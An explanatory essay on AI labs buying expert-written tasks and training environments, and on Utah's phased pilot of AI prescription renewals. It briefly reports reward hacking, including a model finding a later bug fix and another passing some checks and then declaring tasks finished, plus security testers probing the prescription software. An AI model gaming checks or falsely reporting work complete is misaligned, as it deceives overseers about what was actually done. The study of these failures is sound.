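The five drug companies that fine-tuned OpenFold3 already had the protein structures it needed. Nobody has kept a comparable archive for most office work, so AI laboratories pay people to create one. Doctors, bankers and programmers write out how they would do a task, or set tasks for a model to practise on. Foody's company, Mercor, recruits such experts. In November 2026, he announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion.

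Some researchers see this spending as a sign that the laboratories don't expect their models to learn on the job any time soon. They argue that a laboratory that did expect this wouldn't need to buy expert data.

### What is for sale

The simplest product laboratories buy is an expert-written example, such as a financial analysis with the reasoning behind it, which a model learns to imitate. Experts also write rubrics, lists of what a good answer must contain, so that software can grade work that has no single right answer. The most complex product is a reinforcement-learning environment, in which the model tries the work itself.

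Barber and Denain, in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at start-ups that build environments. Some of the environments they describe are working copies of Excel, Airbnb or the Bloomberg terminal that traders use. One copy can support hundreds of tasks. A task in the Excel copy might be to turn raw sales data into a table of revenue by region, which the grader would compare with a correct one. Laboratories bought mathematics and coding tasks first, but demand for office tasks, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records in Salesforce, is now growing quickly.

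Many of these products are poor. A laboratory researcher complained that sellers often have an AI build a buggy copy of a website, which is useless for training. Interviewees worried most about reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may find a programmer's fix in a later version of the code.

Laboratories also build environments themselves, and some have an advantage. Cursor makes a code editor and trains its own models, so it can build tasks from what its users do. Those tasks capture deployment experience in a reusable form. Tasks that experts write also contain some deployment experience, because the experts learned on the job what to ask for and what usually goes wrong.

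### One task, from prompt to weight update

Surge AI, a competitor of Mercor, built an environment called CoreCraft that simulates the customer support desk of an online shop for computer parts. The environment contains over 2,500 records, including customers, orders and warranty rules, and 23 tools for searching and changing them. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues trained a model in it (*EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, 2026).

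An AI might be trained to help a customer whose new computer keeps shutting down, and who asks which part to replace and what her order will cost after the change.

1. The model receives her message, the shop's policies and a list of the tools.
2. It looks up her order, checks whether the parts suit one another, and writes a reply. It does this 16 times, each time in a separate copy of the shop, so a change it makes in one attempt doesn't affect the others.
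3. A second language model marks each reply against the expert's rubric. The rubric might require the reply to say that the power supply is too weak for the graphics card, recommend one that fits, give the right total and state the returns policy correctly. A reply that does three of these four things scores 0.75.
4. The training software compares each score with the others:

   advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

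If half the attempts score 0.5 and half score 1, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the weaker attempts have an advantage of −1 and the stronger ones +1. The software then adjusts the weights to make the words and tool calls in the stronger attempts more likely and those in the weaker attempts less likely. The adjusted model then moves on to other tasks.

This method, group relative policy optimization, compares an attempt with other attempts, rather than with a prediction as in the robots' practice. It gives every step in an attempt the same credit. If a good attempt included a pointless search, training reinforces the search too. It takes many more attempts to show that the search didn't help, which a new employee could learn from one remark by a colleague.

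The model learns nothing from a task if all its attempts get the same score, because every advantage is then zero. Buyers therefore want tasks that a model can pass occasionally, and some of Barber and Denain's interviewees asked for at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a pass rate of 2%, 16 attempts have about a 28% chance of including a success, and 64 have about a 73% chance. CoreCraft's rubrics help because two failed attempts can earn different partial credit.

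### Prices and sales

Barber and Denain's interviewees said that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and that a very complex programming task occasionally costs $20,000. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, but a faithful copy of a product like Slack can cost $300,000. Exclusive rights make a deal four or five times as expensive. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that a laboratory spends about $2,400 on computing for each task, so a badly made task can waste more money than it cost to buy.

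In September 2025, the news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. Anthropic is a smaller company, but the comparison suggests that purchased environments still cost far less than computing.

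In *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿*, 茄子 (2026) relays The Information's account of a Mercor financial document. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% on a year earlier and more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that make foundation models. Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to the experts.

Its rivals are growing too. Inc. Russia, relaying TechCrunch, reports that Handshake's annualized revenue (a recent month's sales multiplied by 12) has passed $1 billion and that Micro1's grew from $100 million to $500 million in eight months. Only $150 million to $200 million of that $500 million is net revenue. Micro1 also sells some ready-made data to several customers at once, with a gross margin of 80–90%. Mercor is looking for customers among Chinese model developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as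 Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

### The argument from spending

Patel argued in December 2025 that if the laboratories' models will soon learn on the job, there is no point in building each skill into them beforehand, and if they won't, AI that can do most human work is not close. People can start work without first rehearsing every program they might ever use.

Patel quotes a similar argument by the researcher Beren Millidge. Laboratories have spent billions of dollars on experts who write questions and sample answers aimed at particular abilities. Millidge compares this to earlier expert systems, in which programmers tried to write specialists' reasoning directly into code. Specialists now supply examples of their reasoning, which the model imitates. He concludes that the models still lack the core of human learning, though he says this lengthened his expected timelines only slightly.

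The inference can be set out in three steps.

1. A laboratory that expected its models to learn on the job soon wouldn't pay much to teach them job skills in advance.
2. The laboratories pay a great deal for this.
3. So they don't expect their models to learn on the job soon.

The second step is sound, at least by the standards of ordinary companies. The first is open to several objections.

Amodei's objection is the one he drew from GPT-2, that a wide range of tasks is meant to make the model generalize, not to teach it each skill. He did concede to Patel that there is a puzzle, because models train on trillions of words and no person sees nearly that many. His guess is that training does some of the work that evolution did for people, so its cost isn't comparable to the cost of training an employee. When Patel asked why some companies then concentrate on teaching models to use Slack, Amodei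 said he could speak only for his own. (Labelbox, which sells such tasks, sponsored the episode, so Patel was asking why anyone would need his sponsor's product.)

The laboratories' purchases fit both accounts. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but carry over less well to other abilities, and another wanted tasks that draw on common skills. A buyer who wants general ability would have these concerns. But a founder said that office tasks have grown because they are valuable and easy to score, which sounds more like demand for models that can use specific software, such as Salesforce.

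Another objection is that it is cheaper to teach a common skill once than to have every customer teach it. Мінфін's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026) reports Foody's argument that people can teach an agent a job once and the agent can then do it a million times. Teaching the skill once would be cheaper even if models could already learn at work. Suppose a model could learn to make a particular kind of spreadsheet in any office for $5 in computing and corrections. Across a million companies that would cost $5 million, whereas a laboratory could buy 100 practice tasks for about $100,000.

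Patel accepts this for common tools such as web browsers, but he thinks people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company. He also expects future models to pool what their copies learn, so what a copy learned while working for one customer would help all the others. Someone would still have to give the first copy practice tasks and tell it when it was wrong, and such tasks and feedback are much of what the laboratories are buying.

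Some people also told Patel that the laboratories need this training to build an AI researcher, whose copies would then work out how to make models learn from experience. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century. He adds that an AI researcher doesn't need a consultant's skill with PowerPoint, which is a fair point against the idea that all the purchases serve AI research. But laboratories also have to earn money in the meantime, and many customers want models that can make slides.

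### What the spending says about beliefs

Spending is better evidence than interviews in one respect, because a chief executive can make any prediction without spending money. A laboratory would have little reason to buy thousands of tasks about new software if it was confident of releasing, within months, a model that could learn that software as easily as a good employee. Mercor's sales in the first half of 2026 suggest that its customers were not that confident.

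The purchases show much less about what the laboratories expect in 2028. Laboratories use tasks bought this year to train models they will sell within a year or so, so the tasks can pay for themselves before anything replaces them. A laboratory might also buy tasks even if it thinks on-the-job learning will probably arrive soon. For example, it might see a 70% chance that such learning will arrive early enough to make a $1 billion purchase worthless, and a 30% chance that the purchase will bring in $5 billion. The expected revenue is $1.5 billion, which is more than the price, so the laboratory should buy the tasks even though it will probably lose the money.

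Competition makes these purchases even weaker evidence of what laboratories believe about the longer term, because a laboratory that stopped buying would risk falling behind its rivals on office work for a year. The total spent also doesn't show whether the training generalizes, which is the part of Amodei's reply that experiments can test.

### Whether practice carries over

Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 CoreCraft tasks in a single pass. At the prices Barber and Denain report, a set that size would cost between $200,000 and $2 million. Mehta and colleagues then tested the model on 150 new CoreCraft tasks and on benchmarks built by other groups.

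| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks at the same simulated shop | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| Calling several software functions at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| Customer service at another simulated shop | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Long tasks across 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The last result is the most interesting because that benchmark includes jobs, such as managing servers and marking students' work, that have little to do with computer parts. The model also became more reliable on it, solving 19 of the 108 tasks in all three runs, up from 10.

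One mistake that Mehta and colleagues describe shows how this could happen. They asked GPT-5.2 to find every order for a product in November. The search tool returned ten orders, its maximum, going back only to 18 November, and GPT-5.2 reported them as the complete list. Learning to suspect that a list of exactly ten results is incomplete would help a model at any company.

However, this is a study of one model by Surge, which sells environments. Mehta and colleagues attribute the transfer partly to CoreCraft's realism and its expert-written rubrics, but they didn't train a second copy of the model on cheaper or less realistic tasks, so practice with almost any set of tools might have produced some of the same gains.

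Training can also make a model worse at other work. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1, a small model with eight billion parameters, in one of four simulated environments at a time (an online shop, a household, a science laboratory and a box-pushing puzzle) and tested it in the others. After training in the shop, the model's success on new shopping tasks rose by 23.6 percentage points, but its success on household chores fell from 25.8% to 10.8%. For a version first trained on examples from three of the environments, further training in any one environment reduced success in all the others.

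Training on the abstract box puzzle preserved the model's other abilities better than training on the household simulation did, so realism didn't explain the differences between environments. Liu and colleagues think that how much information the model has to sort through and how far ahead it has to plan matter more than realism, though four environments are too few to establish this.

They did test part of the idea by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to what the model saw. When the model practised shopping with these details added, its success on household chores fell only to 17.8%. The model had probably been relying on quirks of the shop, and the added details made that harder. CoreCraft also contains plenty of clutter, including incomplete records and conflicting dates, so its training may transfer more because of that clutter than because CoreCraft resembles a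 real company.

In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (August 2026), Yao, Pang and colleagues got a much more encouraging result with another small model, Qwen3-8B, which completed tasks by typing commands into a computer. They trained one version on all eight kinds of practice task and another on only two, debugging and system administration. The table shows some of the results on about 300 tasks that neither version had practised.

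| Kind of task | Before practice | After practice on two kinds | After practice on all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | 43.5% | 52.2% | 54.3% |
| System administration | 26.2% | 46.4% | 52.4% |
| Data | 29.2% | 47.7% | 56.9% |
| Numerical work | 45.5% | 57.6% | 69.7% |
| Security | 21.9% | 46.9% | 40.6% |
| All eight kinds | 32.3% | 49.2% | 53.9% |

The second version succeeded more often in all six kinds of task it hadn't practised. Overall, it improved more than three-quarters as much as the version that practised everything. It practised on far fewer tasks, about 800, so the smaller number of tasks, rather than the missing kinds, may explain some of the remaining gap.

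Yao and colleagues think practice mainly changes a model's habits, such as whether it keeps repeating a command that has failed. They looked for 60 skills in the model's work and found that those it rarely used before practice were still rare afterwards. The model's habits predicted success on a task fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.74, while the skills it used predicted success little better than chance. Habits like these are useful in almost any job, which supports Amodei's view.

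On this account, though, practice may teach a model to check its work, but it probably won't teach skills such as accounting, which have to come from somewhere else. Before the practice, the researchers had trained the model on examples of other agents at work. A version trained on varied examples did much better after practice than one trained on a narrow set of the same size, although the two had performed about equally beforehand.

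Task quality also mattered. Yao and colleagues checked a public collection of practice tasks and found at least one flaw in more than 60% of them. Compared with models trained on the full collection, models trained on a filtered set with fewer than 30% of the tasks gained about twice as much on one benchmark and 30% more on another. In an earlier experiment with a different collection, a model that received partial credit learned to pass some of the checks and then declare the task finished. Its scores rose on tasks similar to those it had practised but fell on outside benchmarks. A laboratory's spending on tasks therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much its models learn from them.

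The three studies' results may conflict less than they seem to. All of Yao's tasks involve typing commands to a computer, so habits learned on one kind of task can easily apply to another, whereas a household and an online shop call for quite different actions. Surge's model was also more than 40 times the size of the other two, and larger models may lose less existing skill when they learn something new. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

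Laboratories train on many environments together, which should limit the damage that Liu and colleagues found. But the other two studies found only partial transfer, and Surge's model still failed about three-quarters of the long tasks after training. Even a laboratory that aims for generality therefore has good reason to buy tasks that resemble customers' work. None of the studies deployed the trained model at an actual company.

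### An occupation or a company

Foody says that the United States has more than 800 occupations. Rounding that number up and using CoreCraft's figure of 1,000 tasks per job gives only a rough illustration of what it would cost to cover them all.

1,000 occupations × 1,000 tasks × $1,000 per task = $1 billion

This is roughly what Anthropic reportedly discussed spending in a year. Giving every occupation its own $300,000 copy of some software would add $300 million, and computing at $2,400 per task would add $2.4 billion. The total is still a fraction of OpenAI's projected computing budget. A laboratory could easily decide to buy all this without a strong view on whether models will learn on the job.

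Doing the same separately for each company is a different matter. With a million companies and ten occupations in each, the tasks would cost

1,000,000 companies × 10 occupations × 1,000 tasks × $1,000 per task = $10 trillion

Nobody could afford this, and much of it would be out of date as soon as companies changed their policies.

Some companies could still afford to buy tasks for themselves. A bank with 5,000 people in the same job would pay $1 million for 1,000 tasks, or $200 per employee. The furniture wholesaler with one refunds clerk would pay the same $1 million, enough to employ her for 20 years at $50,000 a year.

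Mercor is betting on customers like the bank. Its fundraising documents name Citi as a client, and the company expects makers of foundation models to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030. Foody says an agent needs to know both how a task is done and how a particular company does it, and that no model inherently knows either. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and his claim that models don't inherently know how tasks are done looks too strong, given how well general models already do on GDPval's professional tasks. His claim about company-specific knowledge does hold for the wholesaler's 60-day promise to the hotel chain, which no model would inherently know about.

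The wholesaler's cost depends mainly on how many tasks from its own business a model would need. If training on other companies' work cut that number from 1,000 to ten, the wholesaler would pay $10,000 and might well think it worthwhile. If the model could learn the job from the refund files and a few corrections by the clerk, the wholesaler wouldn't need to buy any.

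## Utah's test of AI prescription renewals

AI laboratories can buy expert examples and practice tasks, but a model can work unsupervised only after somebody decides that its work needs less checking. In Utah, state officials are deciding this for software that renews prescriptions, and they set in advance how many cases doctors should review first.

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive a state rule for one company to learn whether the rule should change. The first clinical use it authorized was a prescription renewal service from Doctronic, which runs a free medical chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. The state and Doctronic signed a 12-month agreement in October 2025, and the state announced it in January 2026. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the service had gone live in mid-December. According to *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*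 (Associated Press, 2026), state and federal laws technically don't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration signalled that it didn't plan to intervene.

### What the software may decide

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms. Despite the title, all the parties signed it. It lists 192 drugs, including birth control and common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. The software may renew a licensed clinician's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

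According to the Office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list also leaves out injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is less strict than it sounds, because the list includes metformin for diabetes and levothyroxine for thyroid disease, and the memorandum names kidney and thyroid tests among the information that can improve a renewal decision.

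Suppose a woman has run out of her blood pressure pills.

1. She proves her identity online and photographs the label on her pill bottle.
2. The software checks Surescripts, a network that records what pharmacies have dispensed. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it sends her case to a doctor.
3. It asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and overdue tests.
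4. It applies clinical guidelines, and either recommends the renewal or passes her case to a doctor.

A patient or her pharmacist can ask for a doctor at any point, and after a limited number of renewals she has to see a clinician. The original agreement divided the programme into phases, and how much a doctor checks depends on the phase.

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review of the software's decisions |
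|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | All of them, before a prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | All of them, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The state has since made the first step stricter. According to the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now has to reach 250 prescriptions separately, and the Office still has to approve the move to phase 2.

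### Who is responsible for a mistake

Utah agreed not to take action against Doctronic for renewing prescriptions without a licence, as long as the company follows the agreement. It gave similar protection to doctors who serve only as the named prescriber and have no direct contact with the patient. Patients can still sue, and Doctronic has to cover any claims against the state agencies involved.

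Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped claims at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. In its May 2026 memorandum, the Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, because the company was exercising the kind of judgment that exposes a doctor to malpractice claims. The Office now prohibits companies in its programmes from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm, and requires them to buy malpractice insurance or insure themselves.

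Every prescription carries a licensed doctor's name, but in phase 3 that doctor may have read at most 10% of them. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, wrote about the programme in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). She considers the contract unclear about the company's accountability for injuries, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

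### Why the state wants a record

In its proposal to the state, Doctronic cited a study co-written by the company's founders as evidence of its software's medical knowledge. Across 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, the software and the clinician gave the same leading diagnosis in 81% of cases, and their treatment plans agreed in 99.2%. Experts reviewed the cases with different diagnoses and judged the software's performance better in 36.1% of them.

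This is decent evidence of medical knowledge, but urgent care differs from renewing prescriptions. An urgent care patient has a complaint to explain, such as a sore throat, while a patient renewing a blood pressure drug may feel fine, and the doctor still needs to know whether anything has changed since the last prescription.

Still, renewing a common drug takes much the same knowledge in Utah as anywhere else, and published guidelines cover most of it. Doctors review the first 250 cases mainly to give the Office a reason to allow less checking. The programme is therefore an unusually clear test of earned trust, rather than of knowledge, skill or local calibration. Weather agencies also ran AI models alongside their old systems before relying on them, but they could check each forecast against the actual weather. Utah's reviewers can say only whether they would have made the same decision.

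### What 250 clean cases would show

Suppose doctors review 250 renewals and find no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is p, and errors are independent of one another, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^250. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^250 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/250 = 1.2%

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The same shortcut works for any large number of clean cases.

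| Renewals reviewed without a serious error | Upper limit on the error rate | Errors that limit would allow in 100,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

A review of 250 cases is likely to catch common faults but miss rare ones. If the software makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 renewals, there is about a 2.5% chance that 250 cases will include one, and about a 12% chance that 1,250 cases will.

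The calculation also assumes that the 250 cases are independent, but the Office now counts prescriptions instead of patients, whom the original agreement counted. Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that many people come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription. If 250 prescriptions came from 125 patients, and the software's errors came from misunderstanding the patient, the record would amount to only about 125 independent cases, and the upper limit would be 2.4%.

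Requiring 250 prescriptions in each group helps, but a risky drug can still go unnoticed within a group. The agreement lists the drugs in nine classes, and the cardiovascular class has about 40. If the Office uses those classes as its groups, cholesterol and blood pressure pills could make up nearly all of the 250 prescriptions, and a heart failure drug might appear only once or twice.

The patients may also be unrepresentative. The Office acknowledges that it doesn't know how people who choose the service differ from those who don't. Early users may be better than most people at describing their health online. Their results are weak evidence of how well the service would work for a confused 85-year-old who takes ten medicines and can't remember what they are for.

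A reviewer can also miss what the software missed. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient collected, but it doesn't reliably show new kidney disease, a pregnancy or a hospital doctor's decision to stop a drug. If the patient doesn't mention these, the software and the reviewer may both approve the renewal, and the case will count as agreement.

### The first five months

Utah published results from the first five months in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare cautions that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own doctors did the reviews. The published percentages would give these results for 1,000 requests.

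| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| **The software recommended renewal** | **720** |
| The first doctor agreed | 655 |
| The first doctor wanted more information | 65 |
| **The software passed the case to a doctor** | **280** |
| The doctor agreed that this was necessary | 193 |
| The doctor thought it overly cautious | 87 |

A second doctor reviewed the cases in which the first wanted more information, and usually disagreed with the first. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either doctor approved it raises the agreement rate from 91% to 97%. This method favors the software, because the second review could only raise its score. A second doctor might also have objected to some of the 655 renewals that the first had approved.

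Nobody outside the programme can tell whether 91% is good enough to move on, because the signed agreement lists how often the software matches doctors as a benchmark but sets no pass mark. Utah officials wrote in *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Medical Licensing Board, that reviewers agreed with the software as often as with one another. This is a sensible standard where competent doctors differ, though it can't reveal a fact that none of them knew.

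About three months after the launch, the Office reported on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that it had heard of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic analyzed the cases where the software and the doctors disagreed and rated the risk no higher than "minor-to-moderate". The Office didn't yet have robust evidence that the service benefited patients, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

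### Objections and changes

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. The Board had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. It argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, because without one a patient can stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Officials replied that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. That is a good answer for phase 1, but the Board's objection matters more for phase 3, when the software's questions would usually be the only reassessment a patient gets.

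In its memorandum, the Office compared this with what patients get now. Busy clinicians often approve refills from a queue without looking closely at recent tests, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency 30-day refill without the prescriber's approval. But the Office conceded that a pharmacist talks to the patient in person, and that past test results matter most in long-term illness.

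Other groups accepted that AI might eventually handle renewals but wanted better evidence. The American College of Physicians (ACP) urged the Board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows that they are safe and effective. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, argued that renewal depends too much on individual judgment to be treated as low-risk paperwork. The state has since started an independent evaluation, which could supply some of the evidence the ACP wants.

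Outside security testers also tried to make the system misbehave and found potential vulnerabilities. The Office replied that its safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevent the software from dispensing controlled substances. Reviewing ordinary renewals can't settle this dispute because few ordinary patients try to deceive the software, while someone seeking drugs might keep trying until something works.

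The state has removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills. Clinicians who had read the list, including members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards, raised the concerns about flecainide, so identifying them did not require a bad renewal. The Office also proposed extra precautions for riskier drugs. For the blood thinner apixaban, for example, the software would ask about bleeding before each renewal, and the patient would have to see a doctor after about 90 days.

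Critics had wanted Doctronic to obtain each patient's full medical record. The Office recommended that the company ask for the record or offer a free video visit, and note the reason if the patient declined both. It worried that a strict requirement would exclude people without a regular doctor, who make up 22% of Utah adults by one estimate.

### Whether the checking is worth the delay

On one reading, the programme's review provides safety that no benchmark can. Real patients may leave out facts that a benchmark would supply, as the participants in Bean's study did. The first doctor wanted more information for 9% of the renewals the software recommended. The 99.2% agreement in Doctronic's study gave little reason to expect this.

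On the other reading, the state is holding back a service that has already shown it is competent while patients go without medicine. The Office cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year in connection with not taking their medication as prescribed. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, but he includes being unable to afford the drug, so faster renewals can help with only part of that share.

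Patients can also get their renewals during Phase 1, once a doctor approves them. If each review took five minutes, 250 reviews in each of nine groups would take about 190 hours, or less than five weeks of one doctor's time. Reaching 250 reviews could take much longer for rarely requested drugs, since a group with ten requests a month would need more than two years.

The first few hundred reviews in each group seem well worth doing, because they could expose a common fault before it reaches many patients. After that, the case for checking every renewal weakens quickly. Another 250 clean renewals would lower the upper limit only from 1.2% to 0.6%, and would still reveal almost nothing about a harm that occurs once in 10,000 renewals. Somebody has to follow what happens to patients to find harms that rare. The agreement requires Doctronic to report any harm it becomes aware of, but a patient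 who ends up in hospital may never tell the company.

The state has been cautious so far. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported in October that a doctor still had to approve every renewal. The agreement's original term ended that month, and it doesn't extend automatically, so the Office has to decide on any extension.

### Other products and later versions

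Utah is using the same method for acne prescriptions. Nolla Health's app, which began prescribing acne treatments in October, needs a doctor's approval for its first 100 patients, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). Doctors will review the next 400 patients' prescriptions after they are issued, then at least 10% each month. Even if doctors find no errors in the first 100, the upper limit on the error rate would still be 3%, but the most likely harm from an acne cream is irritated skin. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that third-party evaluators will help oversee the expanded programme.

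Each company has to build its own record. August AI, which has permission to test a similar refill service, can't use Doctronic's results to reduce how much its own software is checked.

Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune its system to approve more renewals, now that doctors have judged many of the system's referrals overly cautious. The agreement allows regular updates and doesn't require the count of reviewed cases to restart after an update. A tuned version would approve some requests that the earlier version sent to a doctor, so the earlier version's 250 cases can't show how often those approvals would be wrong.
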